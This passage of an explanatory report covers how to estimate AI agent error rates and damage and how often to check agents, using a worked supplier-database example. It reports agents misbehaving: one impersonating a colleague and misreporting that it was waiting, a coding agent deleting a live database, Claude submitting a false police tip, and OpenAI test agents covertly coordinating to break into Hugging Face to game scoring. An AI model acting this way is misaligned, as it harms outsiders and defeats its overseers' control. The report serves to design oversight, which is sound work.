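An error can do more damage without making new errors more likely. The $0.80 of damage per later action already covers the supplier agent's copies of wrong bank details, so counting each copy as a new error would count its damage twice. The error rate rises only if an earlier event makes the agent more likely to go wrong in a new way.

A false belief can make an agent's later mistakes seem reasonable. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

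Seeing its own earlier mistakes can also make a model less accurate. Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models both the plan and the facts for a long task, so that only the execution could go wrong. Accuracy per step fell as the task continued, and models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained their own mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not. A deployer should therefore test for the effect rather than assume it.

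Long runs can also push the original instructions out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When the history outgrows the window, the surrounding software drops or summarises the older parts. Wang, Bai and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses earlier notices about who owns which files. They distinguish this from cases where the instruction is still in the context but the agent no longer acts on it, as when a database agent told never to touch the payments tables later proposed deleting an index on them.

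Suppose the supplier agent starts with a rule never to merge companies with different tax numbers, and a summary at action 1,200 leaves the rule out. The error rate for merges would jump at that point and stay high. The average error rate for the whole night would be too high for the first 1,200 actions and too low for the last 800.

Errors can spread between agents too. In 10 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, a managing agent passed its team a garbled or substituted task, and the team worked on the wrong question. Agents can also reuse each other's false statements, so errors in a team may not be independent. If four sub-agents share the supplier records and one adopts a bad shortcut, the others may too.

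### How much self-correction helps

A mistake does no lasting harm if the agent repairs it before anything depends on it. If the supplier agent repaired half of its harmful errors in time, its effective error rate would fall from 0.0005 to 0.00025, and its chance of getting through the night without lasting harm would rise from 37% to 61%.

Agents sometimes recover from their mistakes. METR's 2025 paper compared failed runs of an older GPT-4 model with those of a newer model and found the newer one much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. Cotra points to very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, on which agents have done work that would take a human weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested, which would be hard to explain if every early mistake ruined the run. A compiler is also unusually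 easy to test, so the agent gets frequent signals that something is wrong.

Without such signals, the evidence is less encouraging. Chen and colleagues' survey lists as an important finding that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Agents responded to a suspected problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, and never fully removed the error. Successful recoveries are bound to be scarce in a sample of failures, but the study still shows how recovery fails when an agent changes its next action without changing the belief that caused the problem.

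Restarting from a saved state has a similar limit. It would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it after restarting.

Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, each started fresh, and calculate that this would raise success on long tasks to the level of short ones. That works only if something checks every piece and repeats the ones that failed. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of the shortest tasks and 79.8% of the longest. Four unchecked pieces at 92.9% each would all succeed only 74.5% of the time, which is worse than attempting the long task in one go. They also found that giving agents a notepad for their own observations didn't improve long-task scores for any of the ten models and lowered them for six.

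### Estimating an error rate from logs

No general theory can yet predict how reliable a long run will be, and Chen and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. A deployer therefore has to estimate the error rate from its own agent's work, in four steps.

The first step is to define a harmful error and count each one once, where it originates. If one wrong merger leads to 300 bad records, that is one error. Mistakes that the agent repaired in time don't count, so the result already includes the benefit of self-correction.

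The next step is to examine a large number of past actions using evidence the agent did not produce. At the supplier agent's error rate, a check of 200 random actions would find no errors nine times out of ten. If the company instead covers 20 nights, or 40,000 actions, there are far too many to review by hand, so a program compares every changed record with outside sources, and a clerk traces each mismatch back to the action that caused it.

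Then correct for errors the check missed:

e = errors found / (actions examined × detection rate)

If the company finds 16 errors with a check that catches 80% of them, the estimated error rate is 16 / (40,000 × 0.8), or 0.0005. Because 16 is a small count, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.0003 to 0.0008, which puts the chance of a clean night between 20% and 56%. The true uncertainty is larger if errors cluster or the detection rate is a guess. If the company finds no errors, it can't conclude that the rate is zero and needs a different calculation to put an upper limit on it.

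The last step is to break the estimate down by type of action. If 13 of the 16 errors came from mergers, which made up only 2,000 of the 40,000 actions, the error rate is about 0.008 for mergers and 0.0001 for everything else. A typical night, with 100 mergers, has one expected error, while a run of the same length with 400 mergers would have 3.4.

To find out whether the error rate changes during a run, the company can compare the first and last quarters of each night's run. It should shuffle the records beforehand, because an agent that handles the easy ones first will seem to get worse. It can also run the same batch several times on copies of the database. If the same records go wrong each time, they are difficult for the agent, but if the errors fall on different records, they are closer to random slips.

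Any of the following is a sign that a constant rate is the wrong model:

- Errors cluster in a few runs. With an average of one error a night, a constant rate predicts about 7 clean nights in 20, so 18 clean nights and two terrible ones suggest occasional collapses.
- The rate rises towards the end of runs, or jumps after a restart, a handover or a summary of the context.
- New errors are more common after the first error in a run than before it, even on similar records.
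- Several sub-agents make the same mistake on the same night.

A single average can still be useful in some of these cases. Suppose the supplier agent's error rate is 0.0002 in the first quarter of the night, then 0.0004, 0.0006 and 0.0008 in the next three. The expected number of errors over the night is still one, and the chance of none is still 37%, as with a constant rate of 0.0005. But an error is four times as likely in the last quarter as in the first, so the company should use a separate rate for each quarter when it decides where to put its checks.

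## Estimating what an unnoticed error will cost

The supplier agent makes about one harmful error a night, which could cost $25 or $25,000. The cost depends on what the agent got wrong and, for many errors, on how long it takes someone to notice.

### The three parts of the cost

The cost of an error is a sum of three parts:

cost = damage done at once + damage that grows until discovery + repair

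A wrong merger by the supplier agent does almost no damage at first because nobody has used the merged record yet. The damage then grows by $0.80 with every later action as the agent copies the wrong bank details. A clerk also has to undo the merger, which costs $25 in working time (another invented figure) no matter when the company finds the error. If the merger happens at action 500 and staff discover it after action 2,000, the total is $1,225.

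Much of the $0.80 also pays for repair, since each bad copy is another record to restore. The repair cost therefore has a fixed part, here $25, and a part that grows with the detection delay, which is the time or number of actions between an error and its discovery.

Checking at intervals saves money by shortening that delay. A check every 500 actions, if it catches the merger, limits the growing cost to at most $400, but the company still pays the $25. Costs that don't depend on the delay therefore don't affect how often a deployer should check, though they still matter in deciding whether the agent should do the work at all.

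A check can also prevent later errors if it reveals their cause. If the agent has lost its rule about tax numbers, finding one bad merger lets staff restore the rule before the agent makes more. Restoring the rule doesn't undo the effects of the first merger.

### Why irreversible actions need a check beforehand

When an agent deletes the only copy of a file or publishes a secret, most of the damage happens immediately, so only a check before the action can prevent it.

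Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the size of the loss it could prevent. Suppose an agent is about to make an irrecoverable $9,000 payment, and 1% of its payments are wrong. The expected loss is $90, so a check that catches 80% of errors prevents an average loss of $72 and is worth making if it costs $40. For a $900 payment, the same check would prevent an average loss of only $7.20, which is less than it costs.

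Checking every irreversible action may be manageable because such actions seem to be rare. In its February 2026 study of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate the supplier agent would take 16 irreversible actions a night, and a person could review them in about half an hour at two minutes each.

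The 0.8% is an average over very different agents. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. Claude also judged each call without seeing the customer's wider system, so it could not tell, for instance, whether a financial trade was real. An agent that handles email or payments may take irreversible actions far more often, and its deployer should count them.

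In the study, 73% of calls had apparent human involvement and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. These are shares of all calls, so they don't show how much of the irreversible 0.8% was supervised or whether those actions were safe.

A classifier can also check actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes internal cases where the classifier stopped Claude in time. In one, Claude had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

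Another option is to make the action reversible for a while, for example by keeping deleted files for two days. An ordinary interval check then works, as long as someone does it within those two days.

Time limits like this also apply to actions that look harmless. If the supplier agent's run starts at 9 p.m., the 6 a.m. payments go out after about 1,800 actions, and the cost of wrong bank details then jumps from $0.80 per action to a whole payment. The company therefore needs a check shortly before 6 a.m., whatever interval it uses for the rest of the night.

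### How damage grows before discovery

Damage can stay flat, grow steadily or accelerate. If the supplier agent permanently deletes a note about a contract, the loss is the same whether staff notice in a minute or a month. Damage from the copied bank details grows steadily. Damage accelerates when each error produces more errors, as when several agents use each other's corrected records as sources.

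The table compares three invented errors that each cost $400 if someone finds them after 500 actions. The accelerating error does twice as much damage in each stretch of 250 actions as in the one before.

| Actions until discovery | Flat | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | $400 | $200 | $133 |
| 500 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| 1,000 | $400 | $800 | $2,000 |
| 2,000 | $400 | $1,600 | $34,000 |

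Finding an error after 1,000 actions instead of 2,000 saves nothing if the error is flat, half the cost if it is steady, and 94% of the cost if it is accelerating. At 250 actions the accelerating error costs the least of the three, so a company that has always found such errors early is likely to underestimate them. Their cost eventually stops growing, at the latest when the agents have no records left to spoil.

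A company can estimate how fast an error's cost grows by comparing what each error it has already repaired cost with how long it went unnoticed. Suppose one bad merger cost $265 after 300 actions and another cost $1,065 after 1,300. The extra 1,000 actions cost $800, or $0.80 each, which leaves a fixed cost of $25. Real costs will vary more, so the company needs more than two errors to make the estimate. If the cost per action is higher for errors with long delays, the damage is probably accelerating.

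### Scoring the consequences

A new agent has no repaired errors to learn from, so the deployer has to judge what could go wrong with each type of action. Four properties matter most:

- severity, or how badly the error hurts each person or organisation it affects
- reversibility, or whether anyone can undo it, with how much effort and until when
- reach, or how many records, people or organisations it affects
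- visibility, or how soon the error would show itself if nobody checked

Here are possible scores, from 0 (mildest) to 3 (worst), for four errors the supplier agent could make if it had the necessary access. A high visibility score means the error would stay hidden for a long time.

| Error | Severity | Reversibility | Reach | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a wrong postcode | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
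| Merging two different companies | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Deleting a record that has no backup | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Emailing every supplier the wrong payment terms | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Adding up each row loses information the deployer needs, because two errors with the same total can need different safeguards. The merger and the mass email, for example, both add up to 7. The email would bring puzzled replies within the hour, but nobody can unsend it, so it needs approval beforehand. The merger is fairly easy to undo but could go unnoticed for weeks, so it needs regular checks afterwards.

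*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* contrasts immediate harms, such as scams and leaks of private information, with gradual ones, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. Checking individual actions is unlikely to reveal the gradual harms, because they don't become apparent at any single moment.

Anthropic rates the severity of harm in Claude Code from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Harm to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, scores 7. Irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10. To compare manual with automatic approval, Anthropic had a model score sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action, because deleting a database on request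 is not an error by the agent.

The harm scale combines severity, reversibility and reach, which makes it convenient for sorting thousands of sessions but less useful for planning checks. It leaves out visibility. Its published examples all concern the user's own files and company, so it's unclear how to score harm to a stranger. The scores also don't measure financial cost. A wrong merger in the live supplier database might score close to 7 but cost $25 if someone finds it straight away.

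### Three incidents and their timing

Three incidents from 2026 show how much detection delays can vary.

| Incident | Harmful action | Discovery by the agent's operator | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes PocketOS's database | 24 April | 24 April | Almost none |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | From 10 July | 20 July | 10 days |

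PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, recounts how its founder, Jeremy Crane, gave a routine task to a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which erased the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Crane was watching the screen, but he only understood that something was wrong when text messages arrived about systems going down.

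Periodic checks could not have helped, and a person watching live didn't help either. The infrastructure provider, Railway, carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. A request for approval that named the live database would probably have stopped it.

Crane noticed the deletion almost immediately, but the outage still lasted 30 hours and left rental companies without their reservation records, according to the OECD incident database entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A deployer should therefore estimate how long it takes to recover from an error as well as to discover it. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). With that delay, a similar deletion would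 be reversible for two days.

The false police tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited purchases, logins and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

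Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It then took nine days to tell the police, and incident-reporting deadlines can shorten only that second delay. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

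Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is a fair description of what happened, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the next false tip could do, because it was luck that a spam filter caught this one. If detectives had followed up the tip, the harm would have grown with every hour they spent on it. An automatic check on forms before they were sent to real websites could have stopped the submission. A daily review of the logs would have been too late to stop it, but would have let Anthropic ask the police the next day to discard the tip.

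The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, grew out of OpenAI's tests of its models' cybersecurity skills. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave each other messages. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed the timing from the agents' transcripts (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They date the first message to the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined the message exchange.

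This is the accelerating pattern, although part of the growth came from OpenAI launching more agents on 10 and 11 July. The growth also stopped as the agents' runs ended, and activity fell sharply. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

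According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert started the investigation on 19 July, and staff found the connection to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. A daily check of the agents' communications could have found the messages on 9 July, before the agents obtained working Hugging Face credentials, but a check on 12 July would have come after the attack's peak.

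But OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs. In late May, one team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and Axios reports that on-call staff traced it to the message board but decided not to stop the test. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and unintentionally erased the messages. Those leading the outage response didn't know the message board existed. More frequent checks would not have been enough, because the people who found the problem neither stopped the agents nor made sure that others knew.

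An automatic monitor that could stop the run would have suited this case best. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the guardrails in OpenAI's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but the tests ran with reduced safeguards. Anthropic, which had similar incidents, now uses such a monitor in its own tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes it as a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

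### How cost estimates go wrong

Companies tend to count only the costs they pay themselves. In all three incidents, outsiders (car rental firms, a police department and another technology company) bore part of the cost. The supplier agent's $0.80 covers only the time of the company's own staff. If a supplier has to borrow money because its payment went to the wrong account, the company's records don't show that cost. If outsiders lose another $0.80 per action, the true cost of delay is twice the estimate and the company will check too rarely. Estimating the two amounts separately helps because a regulator will care about the total even if the company doesn't.

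Averages based on past errors can miss rare large losses. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost $100 and the other one costs $100,000, so the true average is $1,099. A company that has recorded 50 errors has about a 60% chance of never having seen the expensive kind. If it hasn't, it would estimate the average at $100, about one-eleventh of the true figure.

Average risk scores have the same weakness. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of tool calls from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings for similar actions. Automated cryptocurrency trading averaged only 2.2, although a single bad trade could be ruinous. Anthropic warns that averages can hide the riskiest deployments. A deployer should therefore also estimate a worst case, based on everything the agent has permission to do. Crane's agent was given a routine task, but it also had access to credentials that could be used to delete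 the whole database.

Unnoticed errors don't appear in the records, and finding them can take a very large search. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its models only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a far larger search that brought the total to four.

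Unrecorded errors also distort the estimate of detection delay, because the errors that surface without a review are mostly the ones that surface quickly. Suppose the supplier agent makes 20 errors, of which 10 surface after 50 actions and 10 after 1,500. If the company records all of the first group but only two of the second, it will calculate an average delay of about 290 actions instead of 775. At $0.80 per action, it would estimate the average cost of delay at $233 instead of $620. The company should therefore base its estimate on errors found by systematically reviewing past work, such as the 16 from its review of 40,000 actions, and not on complaints.

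## Calculating how often to check

A company can calculate the cheapest interval between checks if it knows what a check costs, how often its agent makes a harmful error, and how fast the damage grows. For the supplier agent, a check costs $40, the agent makes one harmful error in 2,000 actions, and each action it takes while an error goes unnoticed adds $0.80 of damage.

### The cheapest interval

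Let c be the cost of a check, e the error rate, h the damage an unnoticed error does with each later action, and k the number of actions between checks. Assume for now that each check finds every error the agent has made since the previous check.

Checking every k actions costs c/k per action. An error can occur anywhere between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval and does h × k/2 of damage. Each action has a probability e of starting such an error, so the expected cost per action is

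c/k + e × h × k/2

As k grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/k² + e × h/2, to zero gives the interval with the lowest cost:

k = √(2c / (e × h))

For the supplier agent, the interval is the square root of 80 / 0.0004, or about 447 actions, which take about 2 hours and 14 minutes. A night of 2,000 actions contains four or five such intervals.

| Checks per night | Interval | Cost of checks | Expected damage | Total |
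|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | $40 | $800 | $840 |
| 2 | 1,000 | $80 | $400 | $480 |
| 4 | 500 | $160 | $200 | $360 |
| 5 | 400 | $200 | $160 | $360 |
| 10 | 200 | $400 | $80 | $480 |
| 20 | 100 | $800 | $40 | $840 |

The last check in each row is the one staff make in the morning. Four or five checks cost $360, compared with $840 for either a single check at the end or 20 checks. The fixed $25 repair cost would add the same amount to every row.

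The $40 should include the full cost of a check. If the agent has to stop until the reviewer finishes, c should also include the cost of its idle time.

### How the interval responds to the estimates

The interval changes more slowly than the figures used to calculate it because the formula takes a square root. If the damage per action quadrupled to $3.20, the interval would halve to about 224 actions. Quadrupling the error rate would have the same effect, and quadrupling the cost of a check would double the interval.

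The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so a run of 4,000 actions should still have a check about every 447 actions. That means nine checks and a total cost of about $716. Leaving the same run unchecked until the end would cost $3,240, because errors would go unnoticed for much longer.

The formula also works well with rough estimates. An interval r times as long as the best one costs (r + 1/r)/2 times the minimum, so an interval twice or half as long as the best one costs 25% more. The company's review of 40,000 past actions put its error rate between 0.0003 and 0.0008. The best interval would be 577 actions at the lower rate and 354 at the higher one, but keeping the interval at 447 would cost only about 3% more than the minimum in either case.

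Larger estimation errors raise costs more. If outsiders lose another $0.80 per action that the company doesn't count, the interval with the lowest combined cost to the company and outsiders is 316 actions. A company that underestimated its error rate a hundredfold would choose an interval ten times too long and pay five times the minimum cost.

### When the gaps should shrink during a run

Equal gaps are right only if the error rate and the damage per action stay the same throughout the run. Suppose the supplier agent's error rate is 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0006 and 0.0008 in successive quarters of the night. The formula gives intervals of 707, 500, 408 and 354 actions for those quarters. With four checks, the company could use gaps of about 690, 500, 425 and 385 actions. That would cost about $336 a night, compared with $360 for equal gaps.

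The saving is small because the average rate hasn't changed. A change in the kind of work can matter more. On a night with 400 mergers instead of the usual 100, the agent makes an average of 3.4 errors instead of one, so the interval between checks should fall to about 240 actions throughout the night.

If the damage from each error starts small and then speeds up, checks should still be evenly spaced, but leaving too long between them becomes far more expensive. The accelerating error in the cost estimates does twice as much damage in each stretch of 250 actions as in the one before. For that error, the cheapest interval between checks is about 430 actions, and the night costs about $310. With a single check in the morning, it would cost about $6,000.

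The gaps between checks should shrink if errors become more harmful as the run goes on. For example, if four more agents started copying from the supplier records at action 1,000, and that doubled the damage per action to $1.60, the interval should fall from 447 to 316 actions from then on.

Scheduling checks around a fixed deadline can add little to the cost. The supplier payments go out at 6 a.m., at about action 1,800. The first four checks come every 440 actions, so the fourth is at 5:48 a.m., before the payments go out. Staff make a fifth check when they arrive. The total cost is about $366, only $6 more than the schedule set without regard to the payments.

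A deployer can also schedule each check based on the result of the previous one. In the agent system described in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a reviewing model can let the agent continue but mark the case as urgent, which brings the next review forward. The supplier company could similarly halve the interval after any check that finds an error, since one error is evidence that the error rate may have risen.

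### Checks that miss errors

Real checks miss things. Let d be the detection rate. An error still waits half an interval on average for its first check. Each miss then adds a whole interval, and the average number of misses is 1/d − 1. The mean delay is therefore

k/2 + k(1/d − 1) = k(1/d − 1/2)

and the cheapest interval becomes

k = √(c / (e × h × (1/d − 1/2)))

| Detection rate | Cheapest interval | Cost per night |
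|---|---|---|
| 100% | 447 actions | $358 |
| 90% | 404 actions | $396 |
| 80% | 365 actions | $438 |
| 50% | 258 actions | $620 |

These costs assume that the work continues the next night, so later checks can still find what earlier ones missed. The detection rate of a person or program has to be measured, and it varies a great deal between checkers.

The formula assumes that errors persist until a check finds them and that misses are independent, so an error missed by one check has the same chance of being missed by the next. The second assumption is often unrealistic. A clerk who mistakenly accepts a merger of two companies with similar names at 11 p.m. will probably accept it again at 1 a.m.

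Industrial safety engineers have studied the opposite assumption, that a check always finds some kinds of fault and never finds others. Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, analysed oxygen sensors that get a quick inspection every three months and a full test once a year. They assumed a set of test records in which the inspections found 16 failures and the full tests found 35. From these records, they estimated that the quick inspection could detect 42% of failures and that the rest would stay hidden until the full test.

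Suppose the supplier company's overnight check always finds half of the errors and can never find the other half, while the full morning check finds everything. The hidden half costs $400 a night however often the company runs the overnight check. Changing the interval affects only the cost of the visible half, so the formula should use half the error rate. The cheapest interval is then 632 actions, up from 258 when each overnight check had an independent 50% chance of finding each error.

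So a low detection rate is a reason to check more often only if repeating the check can catch errors it missed before. If the check misses the same errors every time, the company should run it less often and spend the money on a different kind of check. To find out which is true, the company can plant known errors, run the check twice and see whether the second run finds any that the first missed.

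Blind spots can also justify shortening the gaps between tests over time. The sensor system works as long as at least two of its six sensors do, so hidden faults become more dangerous as they accumulate towards the end of the year. Brissaud and colleagues calculated that the best gaps were 4.8, 3.0, 2.3 and 1.9 months. Compared with testing every three months, this schedule reduced the average probability of failure by about 10% without any additional tests.

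### The same rule in computing and industrial safety

The interval formula predates AI agents. Large scientific computations can run for days on thousands of processors, and a crash destroys any unsaved work. Programs therefore save copies of their state, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. J. W. Young published a rule for choosing the interval in 1974, and J. T. Daly refined it in 2006.

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) gives Young's rule for the interval between checkpoints as √(2Cμ) + C, where C is the time it takes to save a checkpoint and μ is the mean time between failures. The second C is added because the interval includes the time spent saving. One of the paper's examples is a machine with 100,000 components that each fail an average of once a century, so something fails every 8.76 hours on average. If saving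 takes 10 minutes, the program should save about every 100 minutes.

The same rule gives the supplier agent's interval. The agent makes an error every 2,000 actions on average, and a $40 check costs as much as 50 actions of delay at $0.80 each. The interval is the square root of 2 × 50 × 2,000, which is again about 447 actions. The average loss is half an interval for any pattern of failures, according to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), so the rule doesn't depend on errors following a particular probability distribution.

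Most of an agent's errors are silent, unlike a crash, which is obvious immediately. Aupy and colleagues studied silent errors in computing, such as flipped bits in memory, and two of their results carry over to agents. The first is that an extra delay in detecting errors doesn't change the best interval between checks, as long as the average delay is the same for every error. If the supplier company's staff always take an hour to act on what a check finds, each error does more harm, but checking more often would not shorten that hour.

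The second result concerns backups, which help only if they were saved before the error occurred. In a calculation for a ten-day computation that kept its three latest checkpoints, saving at the most efficient interval left a 1 in 2,617 risk that an error would have spoiled all three. When saving was ten times faster, the most efficient interval fell to less than 35 minutes. The three checkpoints then covered much less time, and the risk rose to 1 in 2.

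A company could make the same mistake by backing up its supplier database every half hour and keeping only three backups. If a check found an error two hours after it was made, all three backups would contain it. The company could avoid this by checking the records just before saving them and keeping that backup until the next check has passed.

Functional safety, the engineering of systems that must work in an emergency, uses a related calculation. An emergency valve may sit unused for a year, and a fault in it can stay hidden until someone needs the valve or tests it. Under the international standard IEC 61508, engineers assess a rarely used safety system by its average probability of failing when needed. For a single component with failure rate λ and time T between full tests, called proof tests, this probability is about λT/2 when λT is small. The reasoning is the same as for the agent,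 since a hidden fault lasts half an interval on average.

In the proof-test method, the engineer starts from the highest acceptable probability of failure and solves for T, rather than minimising cost. An agent's deployer can do the same when nobody can put a price on the damage. For example, the supplier company might require that, at a random moment, the chance of an undiscovered error in the night's work is at most 5%. Setting e × k/2 to 0.05 gives an interval of 200 actions. This is shorter than the interval that minimises cost, and calculating it requires no estimate of h.

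### A version for agents that redo their work

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo et al., October 2026) adapts the Young-Daly rule to AI agents. In its model, an agent carries out a chain of n steps, each of which depends on the one before. A perfect check follows every k steps. If it finds an error, the agent repeats every step since the last successful check.

An attempt at a segment costs k + c, with the cost of a check measured in model calls. The attempt succeeds with probability (1 − e)^k, so the agent needs 1/(1 − e)^k attempts on average. The expected cost of the chain is

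(n/k) × (k + c) / (1 − e)^k

and the interval that minimises it is

k = (√(c² + 4c/b) − c) / 2, where b = −ln(1 − e)

When errors are rare and checks are short compared with the average gap between errors, this is close to √(c/e). Young's rule in the same units is √(2c/e), which is √2 times as long, or about 41% longer. The difference comes from how much work an error wastes. A crash halfway through an interval wastes half an interval of work because the program stops there. An agent's error goes unnoticed until the next check, so the agent has to repeat the whole interval. *Checkpointing to minimize completion time for Inter-dependent Parallel Processes on Volunteer Grids* (2016) gives an earlier rule without the √2 for programs that must wait until the next checkpoint before they can restart.

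The right version of the formula depends on how the deployer corrects errors. The supplier company undoes the bad merger and keeps the rest of the night's work, so its cost depends only on the time since the error, and it should check every 447 actions. If it instead restored the database and repeated the whole interval at $0.80 per action, the exact formula would give about 292 actions.

Zhao and colleagues tested their formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model got about 5% of steps wrong. A program did the checking, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The intervals with the lowest total in model calls were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula had predicted from earlier data. In a separate test on 100 new chains, a rule fixed in advance set a check every four steps. Of the policies that met the target of at most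 10% failures, this one had the lowest total, and only one chain failed.

This is good evidence for the arithmetic but weaker evidence about ordinary office work, where chains are longer, checks are imperfect and a wrong step may not spoil everything after it. Even in this simple task, the error rate varied sharply between points in the chains. Zhao and colleagues prove that such variation has a limited effect. If the error rate always stays between a low and a high value, whatever happened earlier in the chain, the expected cost lies between the costs the formula gives for those two values.

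### When the cost of a check grows with the work

All of these formulas use a fixed time per check, but a reviewer usually needs longer to review 1,000 actions than 100. Zhao and colleagues show that this can completely change the best interval between checks. If review time is purely proportional to the number of actions reviewed, the total time spent on review is the same at every interval. Waiting then saves no time and gives errors longer to do damage, so the best interval is a single action.

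Most checks have a fixed cost and a cost that grows with the number of actions read, and only the fixed cost belongs in the square-root formula for the supplier agent. Suppose $10 of the $40 for each check pays for a clerk to stop other work and open the logs, and the other $30 pays for reading 500 actions at $0.06 each. The cheapest interval is then √(2 × 10 / 0.0004), or about 224 actions. Nine checks a night would cost about $299, including the damage, compared with $360 for four checks.

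This is probably why programs and people check on such different schedules. A classifier that screens each command before an agent runs it needs almost no setup, so it can examine every action. A person has to put down other work and recall what the agent was doing before each check, so reviewing actions in batches is more efficient. A company can therefore justify more frequent human checks by reducing the time it takes to start one, for instance with a screen that opens at the first unreviewed action.

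### A test with people

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured the user's time instead of money. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, including booking travel and editing images. The participants tended to follow the same four steps: they checked whether the result looked right, searched the history from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from there.

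The model assigns a time to each of these activities and a probability of success to each of the agent's steps. It assumes that once the agent makes a mistake, every later step is wrong until the user corrects the mistake. An algorithm then works backwards from the end of the task. For each possible starting point, it finds the next check that minimises the expected time to finish correctly. Because each step can have its own probability, the checks need not be evenly spaced. In one simulation, the algorithm placed more checks in a group of four unreliable steps in the middle of a task than in the steps around it.

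The main experiment had 48 participants and simulated agents that worked on shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, with success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step. Participants did similar tasks with the model's schedule and with a single check at the end. The model's schedule reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it.

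Extra checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. The average confirmation also took 38% less time under the model's schedule, because users had fewer steps to think about. This supports treating part of the time a check takes as proportional to the amount of work reviewed.

The 13.54% figure probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. Every pair of trials in the comparison contained an error, but the model's success rates imply that about a third of runs would have none, and extra checks only add time to those runs. The model also assumes that users always recognise an error when they look, but participants failed to identify one in 5 of the 40 trials in the preliminary study. Participants tried only one alternative, a single check at the end, so the experiment shows that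 some checks along the way are useful but provides less evidence on whether the calculated schedule beats a simple one, such as checking every four steps.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the agent's reliability in a simulated 16-step task. At per-step success rates of 70% or less, the model placed a check after nearly every step. The number of checks dropped quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

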